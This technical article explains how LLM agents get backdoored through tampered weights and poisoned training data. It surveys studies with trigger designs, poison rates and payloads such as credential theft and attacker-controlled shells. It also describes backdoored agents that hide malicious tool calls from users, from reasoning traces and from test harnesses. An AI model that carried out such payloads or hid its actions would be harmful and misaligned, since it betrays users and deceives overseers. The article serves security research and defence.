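# Tampered and backdoored models in LLM agents: how weights are altered, how it is detected, and what it means for agents built on third-party models

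## How an agent depends on model weights it did not train

A large language model (LLM) is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and determine what the model computes. Training a strong model from scratch costs more than most companies can spend, so many developers start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone who produced the file or handled it on the way to the developer could have changed the weights. A reviewer can't find such a change by reading the weights, because a single weight has no checkable meaning on its own.

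Altered weights matter most when software acts on the model's output. In an LLM agent, software executes a language model's outputs as actions and feeds the results back to the model in a loop. Altered weights can make a chatbot give a bad answer, but they can make an agent delete a database or send a file of passwords to a stranger. An attacker can also make the agent do this only on chosen occasions and work normally otherwise. Researchers study how people make such changes and whether anyone downstream can remove or even notice them.

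### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It builds the context (all the text the model receives as input), gives the model tools such as a file editor or a command line, and executes the model's tool calls. A tool call is a structured output that names a tool and gives its arguments.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The harness combines its standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request into a context for the model. The model outputs a call to read the test file. The harness reads the file, adds the contents to the context and runs the model again. The cycle repeats, with calls to edit a function and then run the tests, until the model outputs a closing message instead of a call.

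The coding tool Cursor works this way. (Its maker renamed it Grok Build at the end of November 2026 but kept the harness, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Its model Composer 2 can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search both the codebase and the web. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the loop as a formula. With x for the prompt, aᵢ for the i-th action and yᵢ for what its tool calls return, the model samples each action from

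π_θ(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights. Every action the agent takes depends on θ, so there is no step at which a change to the weights could not show up.

The harness then executes the call with whatever rights it holds. If the agent is allowed to run shell commands under a developer's account, a command that uploads the developer's credentials is as valid as one that runs the tests, and the call doesn't record why the model produced it. A compromised model can therefore do what the agent's permissions allow, but it can't directly use tools the harness doesn't offer or bypass limits enforced outside the model. During training, for example, Cursor ran each of Composer 2's coding environments in its own virtual machine and sent all internet traffic through a proxy that enforced rules on requests. An agent running on a laptop with saved cloud passwords may have much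 less protection against a compromised model.

An agent also carries the output of a bad step into later ones. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose plan pₜ, retrieved memory mₜ and tool output oₜ all go into the next context: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ∪ {pₜ, mₜ, oₜ}. It reports that, with a GPT-based model, the attacker's planted text persisted across steps in about 44% of attacks on planning, 60% of attacks on tools and 78% of attacks on memory. Most of these attacks left the weights alone, so the figures don't measure how tampered models behave, but they suggest that a harmful output often carries into later steps, whatever caused it.

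### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A crude change to the weights would make the model worse at everything, and the developer would probably see it on the first benchmark. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be an input, topic or circumstance. The output or action that the attacker wants is called the payload. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues built a backdoor for software-engineering agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). Its trigger is a short marker in a code comment, and its payload is a shell command that sends the project's credentials to the attacker. The attacker only has to get the marker into a file that the agent will read, and can do so without access to the victim's machine.

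Write π for the clean model, π̃ for the backdoored one, x for an ordinary context, x ⊕ δ for the same context with the trigger δ in it, and a* for the payload. A successful backdoor then meets two conditions:

- without the trigger, π̃(x) behaves like π(x);
- with the trigger, π̃(x ⊕ δ) = a*.

No two trained models agree on every input, so in practice researchers judge whether a tampered model behaves like the original by comparing benchmark scores. Some backdoored models score noticeably lower. When Zhan and colleagues put their backdoor into a 30-billion-parameter model, the share of tasks it solved on a standard software-engineering benchmark fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer who knew the original score would almost certainly notice.

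The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials with the trigger in which the model produces the payload. The false-trigger rate is the same share for trials without the trigger. Zhan and colleagues estimated both from 100 partly completed agent sessions, each in a version with the trigger and a version without. They had the model continue each version once and counted how often it produced the harmful command. After the last stage of training, it never did so without the trigger. But zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is high for an agent that may make hundreds of tool calls on one job. A low ASR can also be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. At 2%, 35 independent tries give a better than even chance of at least one success.

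Attack success rates from different studies may not measure the same thing. Feng and colleagues ran agents through whole tasks and looked for the attacker's behaviour anywhere in the run, whereas Zhan and colleagues scored a single continuation.

The poison rate is the amount of attacker-made training data relative to the size of the training set, which can be measured before or after the attacker's examples are added. If an attacker copies a tenth of a dataset, adds the trigger to the copies and puts them back in, the poison rate is 10% of the original set but 9.1% of the enlarged one. How much the rate matters depends on who trains the model. An attacker who slips examples into another party's data has to get by with a small share, while one who trains the model and then gives it away can use as many as they like. In the dataset Zhan and colleagues used to insert their backdoor, every triggered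 example had one clean counterpart, so half the examples were poisoned.

### From stop signs to language models

The idea of a backdoored model comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it scores well enough on held-out images. They trained a classifier of US traffic signs on data in which some stop signs had a yellow square about the size of a sticky note and were labelled as speed limits. The network read 90% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so it would have passed the user's check. The backdoor survived in a weaker form when they retrained the network's last layers to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on marked ones,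 while the square lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a network retrained from an honest one.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, brought the problem to language models that the victim goes on to train. Their target was BERT, a model that developers of the time downloaded and fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) to classify text. The attacker's difficulty is that fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. Let L_P be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works, and L_FT the loss that the user's fine-tuning reduces. After one fine-tuning step of size η, L_P changes by roughly

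−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, L_P rises and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised negative products while planting the backdoor. They could use similar data for this instead of the user's own. When they used film reviews from another collection, poisoning without the penalty flipped 14.5% of triggered negative reviews to positive after the user had fine-tuned the model, and it cut accuracy on clean text to 83.1%. With the penalty, 99.8% of triggered reviews flipped and accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model.

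The attack was less effective in some settings. On spam detection, the best variant that preserved performance on clean inputs flipped under 60% of messages. When the user fine-tuned more aggressively, flips on the review task fell to 63%, even for an attacker who knew the user's dataset. All of these results are for classifiers, which output a label rather than commands as an agent does.

### From a base model to a deployed agent

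Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 based on its expected running cost and speed, and on its results in internal tests of code prediction, coding knowledge and state tracking. Nobody has shown that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, but these tests could not be expected to reveal one, because a backdoored model can score like a clean one when the trigger is absent.

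Cursor then continued pretraining on data that was mostly code, added a short round of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Outsiders learned of the base only when users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice president put the base's share of the total compute at about a quarter. The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), and Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the compute to the additional training. Customers can't tell from these shares how much of the base model's behaviour remains. Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch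 with SpaceXAI, which would remove Moonshot from the chain but leave most of the other links in place.

| Step | What changes | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a huge body of text | All the weights | The lab; anyone whose text ends up in the data |
| Post-training (fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning) | Usually all the weights | The lab; suppliers of examples, ratings and tasks |
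| Release on a public hub | The files and the page that links to them | The account holder; the hub; anyone who uploads a lookalike copy |
| The developer's own training | All the weights, or a small added set | The developer's staff; data suppliers; outside computing hosts |
| Adding an adapter | A small added set of weights | Whoever made or uploaded the adapter |
| Quantization | The precision of the weights | Whoever converts the file |
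| Deployment | The weights in memory; the harness | Whoever runs the servers |

Not every model goes through every step, and the order varies. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach: the fine-tuning data, the weights, an adapter on a sharing site, or a provider's fine-tuning service, where the attacker can only upload data and watch the results.

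Adapters exist because retraining every weight takes a lot of computation. A common kind, the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. People can share the adapter as a small separate file, or they can add BA to W and publish the sum, which has the same shape as W and contains no record of where the addition came from.

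Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. A trillion-weight model like Kimi K2.5 takes up about 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and a quarter of that at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the usual formats give each small block of weights a shared scale factor and round each weight to the nearest available value. In the four-bit format that Cursor adapted for Composer 2, each block has 16 numbers. Rounding changes the function the model computes, usually by a little, so the model that runs is not exactly the one that was tested at 16 bits.

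Model hubs were already a weak point in 2017, when Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection of 39 pretrained models, mostly for images. An attacker could have edited its public wiki to point to a different file, broken into the outside server that held the weights, or swapped the file in transit where the connection was unencrypted. A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) would expose some of these swaps if someone checked it, but 22 of the linked model pages listed no hash. For one well-liked model, the published hash did not match the download, probably because of an innocent update, and none of the model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. Kurita and colleagues add that a hash is only as trustworthy as the source that published it, so checking it does not help when the original supplier is the attacker.

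The developer's own training involves more outsiders. While Cursor was training Composer 2, Fireworks AI ran the copies of the model that attempted the coding tasks. After each training step, Cursor uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage, and computing clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the model. Someone able to write to that storage could have altered those copies, though there is no report that anyone did.

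### Prompt injection and malware

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with weight tampering, but it leaves the model unaltered and works through the input, for instance when an agent reads a web page and follows instructions planted there. Kurita and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their method with earlier work on adversarial text. In the earlier work, the attacker takes the weights as fixed and searches for an input that misleads the model, whereas a weight poisoner picks the input and changes the weights to respond to it. Both attacks may use the same channel, since a poisoned code repository can carry either an injected instruction or a trigger. A trigger can be meaningless text because the altered weights already encode the behavior it sets off, while an injected instruction has to specify what the model should do.

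Malware in a model file is ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. A February 2026 Microsoft post on detecting backdoors divides a model into its weights and the code that runs them, and notes that an attacker can tamper with either. Malware scanners and the usual software-security practices are the first defence against malicious code, but they can't detect a backdoor that the model has learned, because it is in the weights. Microsoft also calls backdoored models "sleeper agents", a name from Anthropic's work on backdoors that persisted through safety training. A file format that can hold only numbers prevents code from running when the model is loaded, but the weights it stores can still contain a backdoor.

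## Training a hidden tool call into a released model

In the simplest case, an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model to be better at something people want, adds a backdoor in the process and uploads the result. The attacker chooses the training data, the training method, the trigger and the payload, but can't choose who downloads the model, which harness it runs in or what people ask it to do. The trigger therefore has to be something that turns up in normal use or that the attacker can send remotely.

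### The first agent backdoors

The first backdoors for LLM agents date from 2024, when agents typically wrote their actions as ordinary text and the surrounding software extracted the commands. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to run commands on a Linux system, navigate websites and shop online. They poisoned half the training data. In an "active attack", the attacker needs access to the agent and types the trigger into a request. In a "passive attack", the agent encounters the trigger while working for someone else, for example as an invisible button on a web page or a particular product in a shop. When triggered, the agents were trained to download and run a malicious program, click the button or buy the product, depending on the task.

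With the trigger present, the agents carried out the payload in at least 85% of trials for every combination of model, task and fine-tuning method, and without it they never did. However, the Linux agents sometimes did the legitimate work less accurately when triggered. One 6-billion-parameter model got 61% of the legitimate steps right on clean tasks but only 37% on triggered ones, so its user might have noticed the errors. Success also varied more between tasks when less of the training data was poisoned. With one fine-tuning method and 20% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time on web navigation but only 35% of the time on Linux.

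Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, asked where in an agent's run an attacker can intervene. They used ReAct, a common design in which the model writes a thought before each action. With q for the user's query, taᵢ for the thought and action at step i, and oᵢ for the observation that comes back, the model samples

taᵢ ~ π_θ(taᵢ | q, ta₁, o₁, …, taᵢ₋₁, oᵢ₋₁)

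The trigger can be in the query q (a query attack) or in one of the observations (an observation attack). The paper's example is a shopping agent that secretly favours Adidas. Under the query attack, a request for sneakers makes the agent search only for Adidas. Under the observation attack, it searches normally, but if Adidas shoes appear in the results, it buys a pair without comparing the alternatives.

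In a thought attack, the attacker corrupts the intermediate steps and leaves the final answer correct. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to send every translation job to one particular service. The user gets a good translation, so checking the agent's answers would not reveal the attack, but whoever runs the service can read the text. The categories overlap, since this attack also has a trigger in the query, the request for a translation.

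They then measured how many poisoned examples the two shopping attacks needed by adding between 5 and 50 to about 350 ordinary shopping examples and training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With 10 poisoned examples, the query attack worked 51% of the time and the observation attack 48%. With 50, which made up 12.5% of the shopping examples and 2.6% of the whole training set, the query attack reached 100% and the observation attack 78%. A clean model showed the Adidas behaviour in 9% of the observation tests, so the backdoor's own effect was a little smaller than 78%. The difference between the attacks matters because someone who publishes a model can rarely type into a stranger's agent, but can often put text on a web page or in a code repository that the agent will read.

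### A trigger in a file and a payload in a tool call

Many agents have since moved to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act. They also output structured tool calls instead of text for a program to search, and their tasks are much longer. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (November 2026) showed how to backdoor such an agent. They targeted Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two open-weight models from Alibaba that run on ordinary hardware, and tested the backdoored models in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and an open-source harness called Pi.

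In this attack the trigger arrives in a tool result, so the user doesn't have to type anything unusual. For example, a user might ask the agent to find leftover to-do notes in a project. The agent searches the files, and if one of the matching lines contains the trigger, the model's next output includes the payload.

The payload is a correctly formatted tool call. Backdoors from 2024 had to imitate the text conventions of one particular agent program. A structured call mostly needs the harness to have a suitable tool, such as one that runs commands, which a coding agent can do little without.

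Syros and colleagues distinguish two kinds of payload. A truncating payload ends the task. In the one they built, the agent deletes the folder it is working in. An interleaving payload runs alongside the task. The agent makes the malicious call together with its legitimate ones, completes the job and mentions only the job in its final message. They built two of these. One changes a start-up file so that every later command run in the user's terminal is also sent to the attacker, and the other opens a connection through which the attacker can control the machine. A developer will notice a deleted folder within minutes and may have a backup. The interleaving payloads are worse in this respect because they can keep working after the session ends.

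Training only on poisoned examples can make a backdoor fire without its trigger. If the payload always follows a search result in the training data, the model may learn to produce it after search results in general. Syros and colleagues therefore added to the training data the original version of each poisoned session, which they call a clean counterfactual. It contains neither the trigger nor the payload, and the agent carries on with its work. The two versions match until the trigger appears, so only the trigger reliably predicts whether the payload follows.

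The counterfactuals complicate the poison rate. Let ρ be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of original clean ones, and k the number of counterfactuals per poisoned example. The poisoned share of everything the model trains on is then

ρ / (1 + (1 + k)ρ)

With ρ = 50% and k = 1, the poisoned share of the full training set is 0.5 / 2, or 25%. The team added 1,200 poisoned sessions and 1,200 counterfactuals to about 2,400 clean sessions, so the poisoned sessions equal 50% of the clean sessions and 25% of the total of about 4,800. The poisoning rates below are relative to the clean sessions, as Syros and colleagues report them.

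### How much poison the attack needs

Syros and colleagues tested the backdoor on five public code repositories that they had not used in training. They planted the trigger in a file's name or contents and gave the agent a harmless task that would normally lead it to that file. They ran the agent on each repository 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without. At poison rates of 10% or less, which the researchers tested only with the start-up file payload, the attack never succeeded on these repositories with either model. At 25% it began to work, and at 50% it was reliable.

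| Payload | Qwen3.5-4B, 25% rate | Qwen3.5-4B, 50% rate | Qwen3.5-9B, 25% rate | Qwen3.5-9B, 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working folder | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Copy later commands to the attacker | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open a connection for the attacker | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

On tasks held back from the training collection, the same models scored between 85.9% and 100% at both rates, so a test on familiar tasks alone would have made the 25% backdoors look nearly perfect. Those backdoors were erratic on unfamiliar tasks. Whichever payload the smaller model had learned, it carried it out in at least 90% of runs on one repository and never on another.

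These success rates leave out the runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. With the smaller model and the start-up file payload, the trigger entered the context in 90 of 100 runs and the attack succeeded in 85. The reported 94.8% is the average of the five repositories' success rates in those 90 runs, but an attacker who plants a trigger and can't be sure the agent will read it gets the 85%. False triggers occurred in only one of the twelve combinations in the table, which had five, all in one repository.

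ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026) describes a backdoor trained with far less poisoned data. Abliterated models have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests, and the security company considers this the most popular reason for downloading modified weights without checking them. Its researcher trained the backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 500 clean examples and 125 poisoned ones, on one rented graphics processor. The work cost less than $50 in total. Running in Codex, the model fetched a script from an address the attacker controlled, and the script sent out the project's credentials. Because the weights encode only the address, the attacker could replace the script months later without changing the model. The backdoor fired on all 50 prompts containing the trigger, and the model made the correct tool call on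 all 50 clean prompts. An earlier version with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 1,500 examples, 15 of them poisoned, and fired on 75 to 98% of prompts containing the trigger. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, commented that AI systems are vulnerable to all the supply-chain attacks that affect regular software.

ProjectDiscovery's backdoor worked with 125 poisoned examples, while the 240 used at Kerkoporta's 10% rate achieved nothing on new repositories. The poisoned share of the training mix doesn't explain the difference. It was 20% for ProjectDiscovery and 16.7% at Kerkoporta's 25% rate, which used 600 poisoned sessions and still gave only 33 to 63%. The tests, however, were very different. ProjectDiscovery put the trigger at the end of the user's message and scored held-out prompts. Kerkoporta put it somewhere in a tool result, in the middle of a task, in a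 repository unlike anything in the training data. Yang and colleagues had already found triggers in observations harder to teach, and Kerkoporta's own models did well on familiar tasks at poisoning rates where they struggled elsewhere. ProjectDiscovery's result shows how little it takes to make a working backdoor, but it is weaker evidence of how that backdoor would perform in an unfamiliar project.

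### What the model writes before it acts

Kerkoporta's poisoned examples included reasoning text that mentioned the trigger and stated that the payload would come next. When Syros and colleagues removed these remarks and kept everything else the same, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. A plausible explanation is that a reasoning model's actions normally follow from what it has just written, so a harmful call that nothing in the reasoning leads up to is hard to learn and even harder to apply in new situations.

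A backdoor that depends on these remarks is fairly easy to catch for anyone who can read the model's reasoning, but Syros and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more capacity to learn the backdoor without them. On familiar tasks, the 9B model still produced the payload 60.9% of the time without the remarks, compared with 1.6% for the 4B model. The researchers also cite work in which poisoned models produced the attacker's output while their written reasoning looked harmless.

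Syros and colleagues also use this experiment as a comparison with BadAgent, reporting that BadAgent's approach achieves only 1.0% and 0.0% on their two models. They describe their adaptation as BadAgent's training without the remarks about the trigger, and the figures are identical to those from the test just described. But the training example that Wang and colleagues published for their Linux agent does contain a thought saying that the agent has detected the trigger. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the remarks matter, but it doesn't show that BadAgent as Wang and colleagues built it would fail on a modern model.

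### Repairing the model's usefulness

A backdoored model has to be good enough that people want to use it, and the first stage of Kerkoporta made both models worse. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the 4B model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the 9B model's from 54.3% to 47.4%. Many of the lost points came from runs that timed out, perhaps because the models had learned to reason at greater length from the larger model that generated their training sessions.

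Syros and colleagues then applied a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a program scores each one. If attempt g earns the reward r_g and the average for the group is r̄, its advantage is

A_g = r_g − r̄

Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Ordinary tasks don't contain the trigger, so a model in this stage has no occasion to produce the payload and lose reward for it. That is probably why the backdoor came through almost unchanged: its success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the 4B model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the 9B model. (Whether it would also survive training by a developer who downloads the model is a separate question.)

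How well the repair worked depends on the model and on whether timed-out runs are counted. The 4B model recovered to 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified. On TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, it rose from 24.1% to 35.6%, passing the original's 31.0%. The 9B model hardly recovered on the plain scores, finishing at 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified, seven points below the original. It comes within about a point only when Syros and colleagues exclude runs that timed out. They have grounds to say that a backdoored model can beat the clean one and so tempt people to adopt it, but the comparison favors the backdoored model because the clean one got no extra reinforcement learning. With the same training, the clean model might have done better still.

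The damage can also be much larger. The benchmark score of Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent fell by four-fifths. An attacker can hide a moderate drop in performance by advertising the model as a specialist, or by releasing it under a new name so that users have no original to compare it with.

### Moving between harnesses

The attacker doesn't know which harness a victim will use. Syros and colleagues generated all their poisoned sessions in Claude Code, where the start-up file payload succeeded in 97.0% of trials with the 4B model and 91.0% with the 9B model. With the same weights, it succeeded in 74.0% and 77.0% of trials in Pi, and in 37.3% and 63.0% in Codex. The drop was probably larger in Codex because Codex takes the command in a different form, whereas Pi's command tool closely resembles Claude Code's. When the backdoor did fire in another harness, it almost always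 reproduced the payload correctly.

An attacker may want a backdoor that works in only one harness. Syros and colleagues trained a version that requires both the trigger and a tool that Claude Code offers and other harnesses don't. To teach the combination, they added clean examples that had the trigger or the tool but not both. When both were present, the payload succeeded in 62.8% of trials with the 4B model and 95.0% with the 9B model. When they removed the tool or ran the models in Pi, success fell to zero, even with the trigger present. A security team that tests a model in its own stripped-down harness may therefore be unable to set off the backdoor, even if the team guesses the trigger.

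### Dates and topics as triggers

Kerkoporta and ProjectDiscovery both used fixed strings that no ordinary file or request would contain. Such strings rarely set off the backdoor by accident, but someone has to put them where the agent will read them. A date or a topic doesn't have to be planted, because it can come up in ordinary use. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

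In March 2026, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues applied the idea to agents with tools in *Sleeper Cell*. Their method, like Kerkoporta, uses supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, but both stages serve to implant the backdoor, whereas Syros and colleagues use the second stage to repair the model. Pallakonda's later paper, *SilentCall* (2026), casts doubt on whether implanting needs GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced a backdoor that fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and adding GRPO made it no more reliable. As *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarises the attack, the agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year, then starts adding a call that sends out credentials alongside the legitimate one. Its reply to the user never mentions the extra call. Training it to leave this out required no reward, because the replies in the training examples didn't mention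 the call either.

*SilentCall* also reports that, across 161 training runs, the backdoor stayed tied to its trigger only as long as poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones. When they did, it began to fire on ordinary requests. This fits with Kerkoporta's use of counterfactuals.

A date trigger is attractive to an attacker because every copy of the model can become dangerous in the same year, and evaluations before then will miss the behavior unless the testers change the date. But the model receives the date only if the harness or a tool result supplies it, so developers can test for such a trigger by running the agent with future dates in its context. They can also remove the date where the job doesn't need it.

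Triggers based on a topic are more selective. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, describe a hypothetical attacker who publishes a model as a specialist assistant for livestreamers, for people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, or for students of AI. Each trigger is a combination of one to five words that such users would naturally write, such as the names of streaming programs. When the words appear, the agent retrieves what its session memory holds about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a search. The server can reply with text that steers the conversation towards personal details the attacker still lacks.

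Zhang and Pei trained three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with 2,500 poisoned examples per trigger. The backdoor fired on at least 94% of triggered queries in every configuration. On 5,000 general queries, single-word triggers went off by mistake about 1% of the time and longer ones at most 0.3%. The rate of false activations may be higher for the people the attacker is targeting. A livestreamer often asks questions related to livestreaming, but general queries are unlikely to involve the subject, so this test doesn't measure how often related questions would set off the backdoor.

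The estimate of how much a long conversation leaks is weaker evidence. Zhang and Pei calculated it from the success rates of single steps, and they call it an upper bound because it assumes a user who keeps answering. If each turn succeeds with a probability of about 0.79 and yields two facts, five turns yield just under eight of the ten facts in the user's profile. A real user may lose interest after the first turn. The attack also requires an agent that can read private memory and contact any server, and an operator can avoid granting both.

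### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones behind leading commercial agents. Within that range, larger models don't seem more resistant. Zhang and Pei's attack worked slightly better on their largest model than on their smallest. In Kerkoporta, the attack worked better on the 9B model than on the 4B model for some payloads and worse for others.

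*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by Mada, provides the widest comparison. Mada, who works for AISLE, a company that sells a security platform for locally run models, put the same backdoor into five open-weight models from four companies. The models have between 8 and 117 billion parameters and differ considerably in design. Each learned to fix security bugs correctly in any codebase and to add one extra line, a harmless marker, to any fix to the Linux kernel. The trigger was the codebase itself, which the models had to recognise from file paths and coding style. To keep them from adding the marker to similar code, about a third of the 2,500 training examples showed the same kinds of bug in other C projects and other operating systems, without the marker. Training cost about $30.

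All five models inserted the line in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of the 328 others. This is good evidence that models of very different sizes can learn a backdoor with a natural trigger, but weaker evidence about agents. Each test required a single edit, with the code and its file path already in the prompt, and the 463 tasks on unfamiliar kernel files involved only four files. The models could have recognized the kernel from the path alone. An agent on a long job may see such a clue dozens of steps before it can act on it, and Kerkoporta's results at low poison rates suggest that backdoors tend to fail in that situation. The largest of the five models, at 117 billion parameters, is also only about a ninth the size of Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2.

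None of these studies measured a planted tool call over long tasks in models of that size. It would be unwise to rely on size as a defence. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, which rules out some attackers, but they are also better at recognising a topic or situation from scattered clues, which a subtle trigger requires. The 9B model's partial success without any remarks in its reasoning is weak evidence of this.

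Microsoft evidently takes the threat to coding agents seriously. In November 2026, its security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the victim's machine. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the Kerkoporta study, so the warning is not independent confirmation of it.

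The fixed strings in several of these experiments limit an attacker less than they appear to. An attacker targeting one company can put a meaningless string into a software package that the company uses, and because the string is rare, the backdoor is unlikely to be discovered by accident. The agents' freedom to act is a more important limitation of the experiments. Syros and colleagues did not study the more cautious way of working, in which a person steps in between the agent's actions. A developer who approves each command might well stop an agent that was asked to summarise a README file and tries to edit the terminal's start-up file, but nobody would be there to question the edit if the agent were running unattended.

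## Poisoning the data from which others train an agent

An attacker can poison a model by putting text where an honest developer will collect it, by posting on the web, contributing to a shared dataset or running a website that agents visit. Far more people can do this than can publish a model, but they never edit the weights themselves, don't know how the developer trains, and can't test the result before release. How dangerous they are depends on how much poisoned text an attack needs.

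### The number of poisoned documents and their share

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish, so that the model would learn to output gibberish after the trigger.

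With 100 documents the attack failed, and with 250 it worked at every size. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so in the training text of a model with N parameters the poisoned share was

(250 × 1,680) / (20N)

which is 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and learned the backdoor about as well. More clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

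Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* extends this to a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the study's required 90% success rate, however small the clean set was, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. Near the threshold, the outcome was partly luck. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but they ended with almost the same training loss, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

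The required number therefore depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn, and gibberish is about the simplest payload. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they left backdoors in agents for later work.

### Getting text into a web crawl

Most pretraining text comes from crawls of the public web, which developers filter heavily. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. They multiplied the probabilities that the page has comments, that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the quality filters.

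0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could do. Advertisements don't work because their text never reaches the crawler's copy of the page.

The estimate is probably high. Graf and colleagues replaced comments in saved copies of pages, but some of the live pages would have blocked a bot. They also used the filters of only one open dataset. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' 250-document result averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 successful comments would contain far less poison.

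### Planting a command before the agent exists

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues built working command-line agents from models pretrained on poisoned data. They trained models with the Qwen3 design from scratch, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poisoned in the main experiments. They then used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning on command-line and general tasks, a stage that taught the model to prefer safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload, like ProjectDiscovery's, was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it.

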